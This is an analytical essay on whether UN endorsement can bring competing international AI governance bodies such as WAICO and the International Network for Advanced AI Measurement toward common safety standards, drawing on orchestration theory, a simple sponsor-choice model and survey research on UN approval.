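# Can UN Endorsement Steer Competing AI Safety Initiatives Toward Common Standards?

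## What is UN endorsement, and which AI initiatives are competing?

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had proposed a year before. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In a speech the next day, which the UN published as *Secretary-General* (2026), he called WAICO the "natural development" of an AI governance plan that President Xi Jinping had launched in 2023.

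The UN was a guest in Shanghai, but it did not found WAICO and has no legal power over it. The same is true of the other international AI initiatives that governments have set up, such as a network of testing institutes that the United Kingdom coordinates. The UN can give these initiatives its approval or withhold it. It is unclear whether that approval moves competing bodies toward the same safety standards or mainly makes the governments behind them look respectable.

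The ceremony fits either reading. WAICO's founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. But *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), which draws on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

Endorsement here means any public act by which a UN body or official approves an initiative, from attending a ceremony to passing a formal resolution. An initiative's sponsor is the government or group of governments that founds, funds or hosts it. Endorsement is conditional when the UN gives it only to initiatives that meet stated requirements and withdraws it when they stop meeting them.

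### Who can speak for the UN

The General Assembly comes closest to speaking for everyone, since all 193 member states have one vote each. Article 10 of the United Nations Charter lets it discuss almost any international matter and make non-binding recommendations to states. Most questions need a simple majority, while a few important ones (peace and security, the budget, new members) need two thirds. So a majority can adopt a text on AI over the objections of the countries where most of the leading AI companies work. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, did something similar in November 2026, when it approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union had objected, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

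A resolution without legal force can still matter, depending in large part on its wording. According to the *Soft law* entry in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, UN resolutions often create no duties because states settle on vague language to reach consensus, but precise recommendations can have an impact even when they are not binding.

The Security Council can bind member states, which agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. Lawyers disagree about which resolutions are binding. On the strict reading in the Practical Guide, only those under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace, are. The research service of the German Bundestag concluded that resolutions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, can also bind, and that the Council can issue mere recommendations under Chapter VII. For AI, this dispute probably matters less than the voting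 rule. Any decision of substance needs nine of the fifteen votes and the agreement of the permanent members, who include China and the United States, so either country can block a binding text on AI. A method for testing chatbots would also be hard to fit within the Council's mandate, which is peace and security.

The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff. He can speak, travel, convene meetings and propose names, but no state has to do what he asks. He can praise somebody without a vote, so his approval is the quickest kind the UN can give. That approval may not outlast his time in office, and Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026.

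The UN's specialised agencies have their own treaties, member states and governing bodies. The two that matter most for AI are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. The ITU develops technical standards, which are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. The two agencies jointly lead a working group on AI of more than 40 UN entities, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). The Assembly can examine an agency's administrative budget and make recommendations to the agency, but does not run it. An agency can therefore start working with an AI initiative that the Assembly has never discussed.

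The newest participant is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). According to ODET, the General Assembly created it on 1 January 2025 as the focal point for technology across the UN system, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, heads it. The office has no authority over states, but it organises, advises and helps staff the UN's AI meetings.

### A ladder of endorsement

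Approval from these bodies comes in weaker and stronger forms. One can picture them as a ladder, with the weakest at the bottom:

1. Attendance or praise. Guterres's visit to Shanghai is the example. It took one official, and nothing in his speech tied the praise to anything WAICO had to do.
2. A joint project. The ITU holds its AI for Good Global Summit together with the Swiss government and 50 other UN bodies, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe in a briefing for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank.
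3. Membership of a UN-supported network. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, China among them, had nominated centres to a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building, which is meant to help developing countries gain the skills and tools to use AI.
4. Observer status or a cooperation agreement. Observers can follow the Assembly's meetings without a vote. A cooperation text puts a working relationship on paper. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted one on the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and only the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.
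5. A General Assembly resolution. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 other states backed the text, and it passed without a vote, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The Assembly endorsed a set of principles there, not an organisation.
6. A Security Council text urging states to apply a standard. In resolution 1617 of July 2005, the Council strongly urged all states to implement the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, a body outside the UN that sets rules against money laundering.

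Higher levels of UN endorsement require more governments to agree, so they are slower to get and easier to block. They are also easier to attach conditions to and to withdraw. A network can drop a member and the General Assembly can vote down next year's text, but attendance at a ceremony can't be undone.

### The rival initiatives

China sponsors WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. Its declared purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets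 with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China became the first to ratify the agreement that month, while WAICO was still preparing for full operation, according to EconoTimes's *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name in December 2025. Its stated purpose is to improve the science of measuring what advanced AI systems can do and how safe they are.

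The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, hosts a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. The framework was updated in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the texts G7 leaders issued at their Évian summit in June did not refer to the process.

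Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration, which had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. It competes with the other initiatives more for partners than over safety standards.

The initiatives' sponsors are rivals more than their members are. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Many governments were never offered a place in the older initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Guterres convened, examined participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the OECD's. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none, including 48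 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. Most of WAICO's first members come from those two regions.

### The UN's own bodies

The UN also runs its own AI initiatives, which stem from the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly adopted this agreement on digital cooperation in September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. In it, states committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. IISD (2025), a think tank on sustainable development, traces both ideas to the recommendations of the High-level Advisory Body.

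The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 and limited both to non-military AI. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year the Panel issues one summary report of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly appointed the first members by 117 votes to two, and their terms began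 in February 2026. When the Panel presented its first report that July, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, held alongside other UN conferences for at most two days. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI and the compatibility of different governance approaches. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and the next will be in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). In the consultations, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked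 safety first.

The co-chairs of the New York session have the more ambitious task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Under the resolution, neither body can certify, admit or expel anyone. If the UN endorsed AI initiatives conditionally, someone else would have to check whether they met the conditions.

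### Three meanings of "common standard"

A common standard is one that competing initiatives all apply. It can be a principle, a test method or an obligation, and UN endorsement may not work equally well for all three.

Shared principles are the easiest form of agreement to get. In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). American drafters wrote of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and WAICO's founders of beneficial, safe and fair AI. Sponsors seem to use such words whether or not the UN approves of their initiative, so finding the same words in two charters is weak evidence that endorsement had any effect.

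With a shared test method, institutes in London and Shanghai could test the same model and get comparable results. Guterres asked for something close to this in Shanghai when he called for "common approaches to testing, risk assessment, and responsibility". Developing a shared method takes technical work, starting with shared terms. The High-level Advisory Body found in 2024 that standards organisations had no agreed definitions for terms as basic as safety, fairness and transparency. It proposed an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, but Resolution 79/325 does not provide for this exchange.

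A shared obligation is a duty that somebody checks, with consequences for breaking it. The UN Chief Executives Board, made up of the heads of UN organisations, treats monitoring and enforcement as separate from setting standards, and suggests that the UN draw on its experience with audits, inspections and certification in other fields. Sponsors also have the most to lose from obligations. The US executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. UN endorsement might well persuade two institutes to use the same test while leaving every government free to ignore the result.

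## How can an organisation steer bodies it does not control?

International organisations have few powers for the size of their tasks. Their treaties restrict what they may do, their member states watch them closely, and they have little money or staff. *Orchestration* (2015), the opening chapter of a book on the subject, describes a common way around these limits. An organisation can find third parties that want roughly what it wants and support them, so that they influence people it can't reach itself. Political scientists call this orchestration. If UN approval can move rival AI initiatives toward the same standards, it probably does so in this way.

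The idea came from work on business regulation. In *International regulation without international government*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) were responding to the criticism that international organisations achieve little. They thought critics looked mostly at treaties and procedures for settling disputes between states, and asked for more of both. Meanwhile, firms and campaign groups had been writing their own voluntary standards, for example to certify that no children had worked on a rug. A few international organisations, above all the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had been helping them.

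Abbott and Snidal hoped that such help could ease two failures. Governments leave gaps when treaties are inadequate, and private standard-setters start and change their schemes without coordination. AI governance arguably suffers from both. In an earlier article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009), they had complained of an "orchestration deficit", meaning that states and international organisations were doing much less orchestration than they could.

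In a footnote to the 2010 article, Abbott and Snidal treat their theory as a prediction of what an organisation will do if it wants policy results, but only as advice about what it should do if it has other aims. A Secretary-General might praise WAICO just to keep the UN visible in AI, and then the theory would predict very little.

### From orchestrator to target

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines orchestration as enlisting an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, to pursue a shared goal. The orchestrator works through the intermediary to change the conduct of a target. In the AI case, the UN would be the orchestrator, and WAICO or the International Network would be the intermediary. The targets would be the companies that build advanced AI and the governments that could regulate them.

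Because the orchestrator can't order anyone to help, it first looks for an intermediary that already cares about the goal. It then offers practical support, such as money, or support through ideas and standing, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. This support helps the intermediary influence its targets and gives the orchestrator something to withhold. The orchestrator can bring the intermediary's goals closer to its own by attaching conditions to its support or persuading the intermediary to see the problem its way.

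An intermediary is worth this trouble when it knows more than the orchestrator, has better access to the targets, or is better placed to check on them. For example, a government institute that tests AI models has engineers and sometimes gets to examine a model before its release, while the UN has little of that expertise or access.

Endorsement is the easiest support for an orchestrator to offer. A speech takes the UN little effort and can help an intermediary whose targets respect the UN. Funding builds an intermediary's capacity, but the UN has little money to give, while a sponsor like China has a lot. Information is a more promising tool for the UN, because an institute can use the Scientific Panel's yearly report without accepting anybody's policy. Convening means bringing together people who might not otherwise meet, as the ITU does at its AI for Good summit. Coordination means trying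 to get several intermediaries to divide up the work, avoid clashes or use the same methods. Common standards depend mostly on coordination, which is harder than praising or funding one body because it takes at least two willing intermediaries.

### What a principal can do that an orchestrator can't

*Orchestration* sorts ways of governing by whether the governor deals with its targets directly and whether it can command. The table gives simple examples.

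| | The governor can command | The governor can't command |
|---|---|---|
| **It deals with targets directly** | Hierarchy: a government fines a factory that breaks the law | Collaboration: a government agrees on a voluntary code with factory owners |
| **It works through a third party** | Delegation: a city contracts a firm to run its water supply | Orchestration: UNEP supports a private scheme for company reporting |

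In delegation, a principal grants authority to an agent under an explicit or implied contract. The principal pays the agent, checks its work, punishes it for slacking and can take the authority back. Because the contract is meant to keep the agent in line, the principal can pick the ablest agent and worry less about its motives. The typical problem is that an able agent doesn't try. Abbott and colleagues give the example of towns that hired private firms to manage their water from the 1980s on. Many firms neglected maintenance, and many towns took the service back.

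An orchestrator has to choose partners that share its goals, and may have to accept limits on what they can do. After the war in Kosovo, foreign donors wanted ethnic reconciliation, and their most willing partners were multi-ethnic NGOs run by women, young intellectuals and others untouched by ethnic hatred. These groups had little political influence, because people on every side despised them for refusing to take sides. The donors could do little about this. The NGOs could have gained a following by joining one side, but then they would no longer have served the goal of reconciliation.

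In practice the two relationships overlap. A government rarely cancels a big weapons contract, however late or expensive the work, because switching suppliers would be too costly and embarrassing. Although the government is formally the principal, it coaxes its contractor day to day, much as an orchestrator would.

### When organisations choose orchestration

Most of the theory addresses this question. *Orchestrating global governance* (2015), the closing chapter of the same book, refers to six hypotheses about when organisations are likely to orchestrate. The case studies that Abbott, Genschel and colleagues collected in the book broadly confirm them. International organisations orchestrated a great deal, and states often welcomed this because it gave them some governance without a strong new institution.

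Weak powers push an organisation towards orchestration. States gave the UN's High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development an enormous mandate but limited authority and few resources. Abbott and Bernstein (2014), in *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development*, conclude that the forum has to rely on orchestration. The Global Dialogue on AI is in much the same position.

Veto players, meaning actors who can block a decision, have a similar effect. A formal grant of authority often needs their approval, and some will refuse. Quiet support for a network may not need a vote. Guterres, for example, did not need one to go to Shanghai. By the time objectors notice such support, the network is already running.

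This only works if member states leave their organisation some freedom to act. Hanrieder (2015), in *WHO orchestrates?*, found that states tightened their control over the World Health Organization by paying for specific projects under contract. She also found that oversight interacts with the supply of intermediaries and focality, and that together these conditions can reinforce or undermine orchestration.

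WAICO, the International Network, the G7 process and the OECD are all active in AI and could serve as intermediaries, but far fewer bodies can do any particular task. Few of them can test an advanced model, for example. An organisation's focality is the degree to which others accept it as the central one on an issue. The UN has the widest membership of any AI forum, which adds a lot to its focality among the countries that the older initiatives left out. But a government that wants technical advice on testing would probably go to one of the International Network's institutes first.

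Abbott and colleagues expect governors who care deeply about an issue to insist on hard control despite its burdens, and to use orchestration where less is at stake. The United States and China both treat advanced AI as a matter of national power, so they are likely to want bodies they can direct and may not leave much for the UN to orchestrate.

### When orchestration works

A weak organisation has good reason to try orchestration, but its weakness doesn't help it succeed and can make success less likely. An orchestrator without money has less to offer, and one with divided members may struggle to enforce the conditions it sets.

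Success depends much more on whether the intermediary wants roughly what the orchestrator wants, and keeps wanting it. The obstacle is goal divergence, the gap between the orchestrator's goals and those of the intermediary or its sponsor. Shared vocabulary can hide this gap. The sponsors of WAICO and of the International Network all say they want safe AI. They might even agree that somebody should test models for dangerous abilities, but disagree completely about who should see the results.

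The intermediary also needs the capacity to do its work. Abbott and Snidal noted in 2010 that endorsements can't make up for structural weaknesses in a private scheme. Their example was the Global Reporting Initiative, which wrote standards for companies' social and environmental reporting but didn't monitor or certify how companies used them. UNEP's support could add to the initiative's standing, but it didn't provide inspectors to check companies' reports.

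Orchestration also tends to fail when the intermediary would have to risk serious losses. In Renaissance Italy, rulers hired mercenary captains called condottieri but couldn't make them fight battles in which they might lose their livelihoods or their lives. An AI institute loses very little by agreeing on a glossary of testing terms, but it could lose its budget if it announced that its own country's leading model was too dangerous to release, and no UN endorsement is likely to make up for that.

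Abbott and colleagues describe two ways orchestration decays. If the intermediary is willing but incapable, the result is bluewashing, where association with the UN gives the impression of governance but very little takes place. If the intermediary loses interest, it may leave openly or, perhaps more often, keep up appearances with symbolic gestures. Abbott and colleagues add that even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best option available, because the alternative is usually no governance. This defence seems weaker for AI, because WAICO and the International Network already exist and would carry on without UN endorsement. An endorsement that does not change their conduct could still help one of them grow at the other's expense.

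### Competence against control

Even if the UN finds an intermediary that is both willing and able, it faces what *Competence versus control*, a later article on indirect governance, calls the governor's dilemma. An intermediary with expertise, credibility and the capacity to act is hard to control, because the governor needs its abilities and may fear the trouble it could cause. If the governor tightens control, the intermediary becomes less useful. For example, states let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency onto their sites only as long as the agency doesn't look like the tool of one government.

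The UN could set up its own small testing office and supervise every step, but it might find that no leading laboratory takes the results seriously. Alternatively, it could rely on the institutes in the International Network, whose staff know how to test advanced models, but it would have to accept that these institutes answer to their own governments.

Support can make the dilemma worse over time. After the EU created its single market in 1992, member states helped their domestic banks grow into national champions that could fend off foreign takeovers. As the banks grew, they depended less on their home markets and became less loyal to the governments that had helped them. In the early 2010s many of them lobbied for European supervision. An AI body that badly wants the UN's recognition in its first year may care much less once it has a large membership and a steady budget. If the UN gives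 its full approval early, it may have nothing left to bargain with.

Dividing the work among institutions can help. Hagebölling (2021), in *Concert Governance*, found that when the G7 and the G20 steer formal international organisations, they place them among several institutions with different roles. The UN could similarly ask the ITU, its own agency, to look after shared definitions and leave testing to national institutes.

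Loose control also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. When an elected government delegates a task, voters can in principle blame it for what its agent does, but an orchestrator can disown its intermediary. Critics have pressed this point, and a later review, also called *Orchestration* (2020), takes up their objections about power, accountability and legitimacy. If a body endorsed by the UN approved a dangerous model, the UN could truthfully say that it did not control that body.

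### A small model of the sponsor's choice

Even a capable and fairly friendly intermediary may not do what the UN asks, because the burden falls on its sponsor. A toy model illustrates when conditional endorsement would be enough to change a sponsor's mind. Its numbers are invented, and the model does not come from the orchestration literature.

Let V be what the endorsement is worth to the sponsor and C the cost of meeting the UN's requirement. Let p1 be the chance of getting the endorsement if the sponsor complies, and p0 the chance if it doesn't. A sponsor that complies can expect p1 × V − C. A sponsor that doesn't comply can expect p0 × V. So it adapts only when

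(p1 − p0) × V > C

The left side is the gain from complying. It depends on how much compliance improves the sponsor's chances of approval, so a high chance has no effect by itself.

| Situation | p1 | p0 | V | Gain from complying | C | Does the sponsor adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax endorser | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Strict endorser | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Strict endorser, sponsor has its own club | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 | No |

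The lax endorser approves everyone who complies and nine out of ten who don't. The sponsor values the endorsement at 10 points, more than twice the burden of earning it, but has no reason to change because it can expect 9 points without complying. The sponsor needn't be cynical to choose this, since anyone who compared the two options would do the same.

The strict endorser also makes mistakes, rejecting one in ten sponsors that comply and approving one in ten that don't. But compliance now raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points. That increase is worth 8 to the sponsor, more than the 4 it gives up by complying.

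In the last row the endorser is as strict as before, but UN approval adds only 4 because the sponsor now has its own club that supplies members, money and prestige. The gain from complying drops to 3.2, so the sponsor doesn't comply. Stricter checks wouldn't change this, because even an endorser that never made a mistake would offer a gain of only 4, which equals the cost.

With the strict endorser, the sponsor adapts if it values the endorsement at more than 5 (4 divided by 0.8), but with the lax endorser it adapts only if it values the endorsement at more than 40.

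So strictness is necessary for influence but isn't always enough. When V is low, the UN can ask for less. In the last row, a requirement that cost the sponsor 3 would succeed where one that cost 4 failed. This is a reason to start with shared test methods, which are probably easy for sponsors to adopt, rather than binding obligations. The UN could also make the endorsement worth more by giving complying bodies something others don't get, such as funding or a formal role in UN meetings. How far reputation alone could raise V depends on how much audiences care about a UN seal.

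The model leaves out persuasion. An orchestrator also tries to change how its intermediary understands the problem, and a sponsor that came to see testing as in its own interest would face a lower C, or none. The model also treats the sponsor as a single actor making one decision, but ministries disagree and the question comes up again every year. These omissions probably matter less for the lax endorser, because approval that a sponsor would almost certainly get anyway gives it little reason to start testing, whatever it thinks about testing.

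### When the intermediary belongs to a great power

The last row of the table is also where orchestration theory is weakest. Abbott and Snidal developed the theory by studying institutions they described in a 2009 article as "predominantly private". A group that certifies rugs, for example, has no army, tax revenue or seat at the UN, so an international organisation's support may be its best source of authority.

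Later work covers governments as intermediaries, but mostly weaker ones. Abbott and colleagues mention that the United States used persuasion and material support to try to manage Hamid Karzai in Afghanistan and Nouri al-Maliki in Iraq. Both leaders were notoriously independent, even though the United States had far more to offer them than the UN has to offer China.

China can give WAICO money, staff and a headquarters whether or not the UN approves. The International Network is backed by rich governments and doesn't depend on the UN either. WAICO's member states can also jointly give it instructions, which the UN can't. If the UN asked WAICO to adopt one testing method and its members preferred another, the members would almost certainly win. The theory gives a further reason to expect this, because Abbott and colleagues think authoritarian governments are more reluctant than democracies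 to give up control to third parties.

Still, states accept help more readily from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank than from a former colonial ruler or a dominant neighbour, and a body that looks like one country's instrument faces the same reluctance. UN approval should therefore help WAICO most with governments that are wary of China, which gives the UN some leverage.

But it also gives China a reason to orchestrate. In the cases Hagebölling studied, powerful states acting through the G7 and the G20 did the steering and enlisted formal international organisations. The ceremony in Shanghai would fit the same pattern, with China as the orchestrator, Guterres as the intermediary who lent his standing, and the governments that hadn't yet signed as the targets.

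## How could endorsement serve the sponsor instead?

Guterres's trip to Shanghai could have helped China even if it changed nothing about WAICO. Political scientists had noticed that governments seek the UN's approval for their own purposes long before anyone wrote about orchestration. *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (Claude, 1966) described the UN as "a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do, a function Claude called collective legitimisation. The plainest case is a new country seeking recognition of its independence, but Claude thought the function went far beyond that.

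Governments act as though UN approval is worth having. Mikulaschek and Parizek (2025) point out in *How media coverage shapes the effect of IOs on public attitudes* that great powers make costly side payments to win votes in the General Assembly, whose resolutions nobody can enforce. While China was campaigning for its candidate to run the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it forgave $78 million of Cameroon's debt, and Cameroon's candidate then withdrew (Arias and Hulvey 2024, *China's Leadership of IOs*). The United States must want approval too, since it gathered so many co-sponsors for its 2024 AI resolution.

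An endorsement can benefit its sponsor and still succeed, because conditional endorsement can change a sponsor's conduct only if the sponsor values it. The problem arises when the sponsor can get the endorsement without doing anything in return.

### Why governments found rival bodies

WAICO's sponsor has more use for approval than the sponsor of an old, settled institution would. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) studied what happens when governments and others use one international institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of another. They can take an issue to an existing body that suits them better (regime shifting) or found a new one (competitive regime creation). For example, a group of states led by the European Union set up the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety because they disliked how the World Trade Organization handled genetically modified organisms.

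WAICO looks like competitive regime creation. China doesn't belong to the G7, the OECD or the International Network. Russia's AI resolution is arguably regime shifting, since it took the subject to an Assembly committee where the United States has one vote and no veto.

A government invited to join a new body has no record by which to judge whether it is a serious institution or exists to serve its founder. UN approval helps ease this doubt. It also lets the founder present a rival institution as an addition to the existing order, and WAICO's commitment to the UN Charter partly serves the same purpose.

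The UN may be helping its own competitor. If governments start settling AI questions in Shanghai, the Global Dialogue loses part of its purpose.

### From a speech to a loss of leverage

If the UN praises a new AI body and asks for nothing in return, the sponsor's diplomats can quote the praise to governments that haven't joined. This is most useful with governments that are a little wary of the sponsor, because those governments can tell their parliaments and allies that they are joining something the UN supports. Each new member makes the body look more like a world organisation and less like one country's project, so the next government is easier to recruit.

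Once the body has enough standing of its own, the UN has little left to bargain with. Withdrawing its endorsement also becomes harder, because the body's members are UN members too. WAICO's founding members alone would hold about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly, and they are unlikely to vote to censure their own organisation.

Other sponsors also notice what happened, so the UN would struggle to ask the International Network to publish its test results in return for recognition that WAICO got without conditions.

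WAICO's growth so far is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The first members signed the day before Guterres spoke, so his speech can't have persuaded them, though some may have known he was coming. Others joined later, but at least one, Iran, had obvious reasons to join a Chinese-led body whatever the UN thought of it. Only the governments could say whether the UN's presence influenced their decisions.

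### Who wants approval that asks no questions?

Easy approval may also attract the wrong applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. For example, if a health insurer charges everyone the same price and asks no questions, sick people will be the most eager to buy. An endorsement given without scrutiny should likewise appeal most to bodies with something to hide.

In an example with invented numbers, ten careful AI bodies publish their test results and ten careless ones publish nothing. Anyone who looked closely would rate the careful bodies 8 out of 10 and the careless ones 2. The UN then offers a seal to any body that asks, and busy officials start to judge bodies by the seal alone. If all twenty take it, the seal signals an average rating of 5. The careless bodies gain three points and the careful ones lose three, so the careful ones do better to drop the seal and rely on their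 own record. Once they leave, the seal signals a rating of 2. If the UN had required published test results from the start, careless bodies would have had to publish or stay out, and the seal could have signaled a rating of 8.

Real officials don't rely on a seal alone, so the effect would be milder in practice. Bodies also want recognition for innocent reasons. A new testing institute in a small country may need the UN's approval more than Britain's institute does because it is less well known. Eagerness for approval is therefore weak evidence that a body has something to hide.

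The UN's human rights treaties show that outsiders can learn little from a badge that is easy to get. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Using experiments to improve women's rights in Pakistan*, 189 of the 193 UN members have ratified the convention on discrimination against women. Pakistan is one of them, and the World Economic Forum had ranked it 143rd of 144 countries for gender equality. OpenGlobalRights also notes that countries choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to tell what effect the treaties have. This isn't quite evidence of adverse selection, since countries with good records join too. Research on the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, tests for adverse selection more directly.

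### Does UN approval change anybody's mind?

All of this assumes that people care what the UN endorses. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which they tell a randomly chosen group of respondents about an endorsement and don't tell the rest. Because the groups are random, any sizeable difference between them probably comes from hearing about the endorsement.

*United Nations endorsement and support for human rights* (Anjum, Chilton and Usman, 2021) reports one such experiment, run in Pakistan in the winter of 2014–15. The team interviewed 614 people, mostly students and teachers on university campuses in Islamabad, about four proposals from a UN committee, such as raising the minimum marriage age for girls from 16 to 18. Agreement was 48% among people who heard only the proposals and 65% among those who also heard that the proposals came from the UN. Chilton, in *International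 Law and Support for Women's Rights*, reports the increase as about half a point on a five-point scale. Respondents who heard about the UN also said they were more willing to take action for the reforms.

A rise of 17 percentage points is large for one extra sentence, but it came from respondents who already had confidence in the UN, and the endorsement had no effect on the others. The sample was urban and educated, and Anjum and colleagues say it isn't representative of Pakistan.

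In *How can international organizations shape public opinion?* (2020), Brian Greenhill ran two survey experiments on Americans' support for the REDD+ scheme against deforestation and the resettlement of Syrian refugees. UN endorsement moved opinion more than endorsement by organisations known for technical expertise or by prominent international NGOs. This helps a sponsor whose AI body is technically weak, because the UN is more persuasive than expert organisations but less likely to examine the body's technical work.

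The finding doesn't hold everywhere. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025), in *Public opinion and international organizations*, review a study which found that the World Health Organization's endorsement of COVID-19 measures persuaded only people who rated its expertise very highly. They also cite work on the regulation of technology companies, the closest of these subjects to AI, which found that international organisations and NGOs changed opinion mainly among people with an internationalist outlook. Most research on endorsement concerns support for military action, and most of it comes from Western countries.

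Another weakness of experiments is that they tell everyone in the endorsement group about the endorsement, while most people don't follow UN votes. Mikulaschek and Parizek studied an actual vote, the Assembly's October 2022 resolution condemning Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian provinces. Gallup was already interviewing people around the world at the time, so the researchers could compare answers from just before and just after the vote in 49 countries. On average, the resolution didn't change opinions of Russia's leaders, but it did where the news media covered the UN heavily. A rise of one standard deviation in the UN's visibility lowered favourable views by five percentage points. Reports that dwelt on disagreement within the UN cancelled the effect.

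A speech at an AI conference gets far less coverage than a vote on a war, so I expect it to have almost no effect on the general public.

Arias and Hulvey ran the experiment that bears most directly on sponsors, surveying 533 people in Brazil and 537 in France. Respondents read about the election of a new head of a UN body, who was Swiss, American or Chinese depending on the group. In France, reading about a Chinese head rather than a Swiss one raised trust in China by about six percentage points and made people more willing to accept Chinese aid and infrastructure projects. In Brazil, where people already thought better of China, most of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. But support for China rose by seven points there when people were asked which country they would rather see as the most powerful in ten years.

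The UN's perceived legitimacy fell by about nine points across the two countries under a Chinese head and by about five under an American one. Running a UN body isn't the same as receiving the UN's praise for an outside one, so these figures don't apply directly to WAICO. Still, they suggest that closeness to the UN can improve a great power's image while lowering the UN's own standing, which would weaken its next endorsement.

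### From public opinion to governments

Even if UN approval made people like WAICO more, their governments might still ignore their opinion. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite evidence that politicians consider public opinion when they decide how much authority and money to give international organisations, and think this may hold to some degree in autocracies. But the influence of public opinion depends on people caring about the issue, and few voters are likely to care which AI testing network their country belongs to.

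Governments can also rebut UN criticism. Greenhill and Reiter (2022), in *Beware the Backlash*, told some Americans that international organisations had criticised the overuse of solitary confinement in US prisons as a breach of the UN's Convention Against Torture. The criticism didn't move opinion in the intended direction, and a US government denial neutralised many concerns people might otherwise have had. Democrats responded much as Republicans did, even though the survey took place in 2019, under a president most Democrats opposed. If UN disapproval has this little effect on domestic opinion, a great power has little reason to fear how its own voters would react to losing an endorsement.

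The likelier audience is other governments. According to research on war, leaders in third countries can learn something about the intentions of a state using force from the UN's approval. A foreign ministry might similarly take approval of WAICO as a sign that China means to work within the UN system. Survey experiments on the general public can't measure this effect. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) noted that researchers had paid little attention to the people who take part in making foreign policy.

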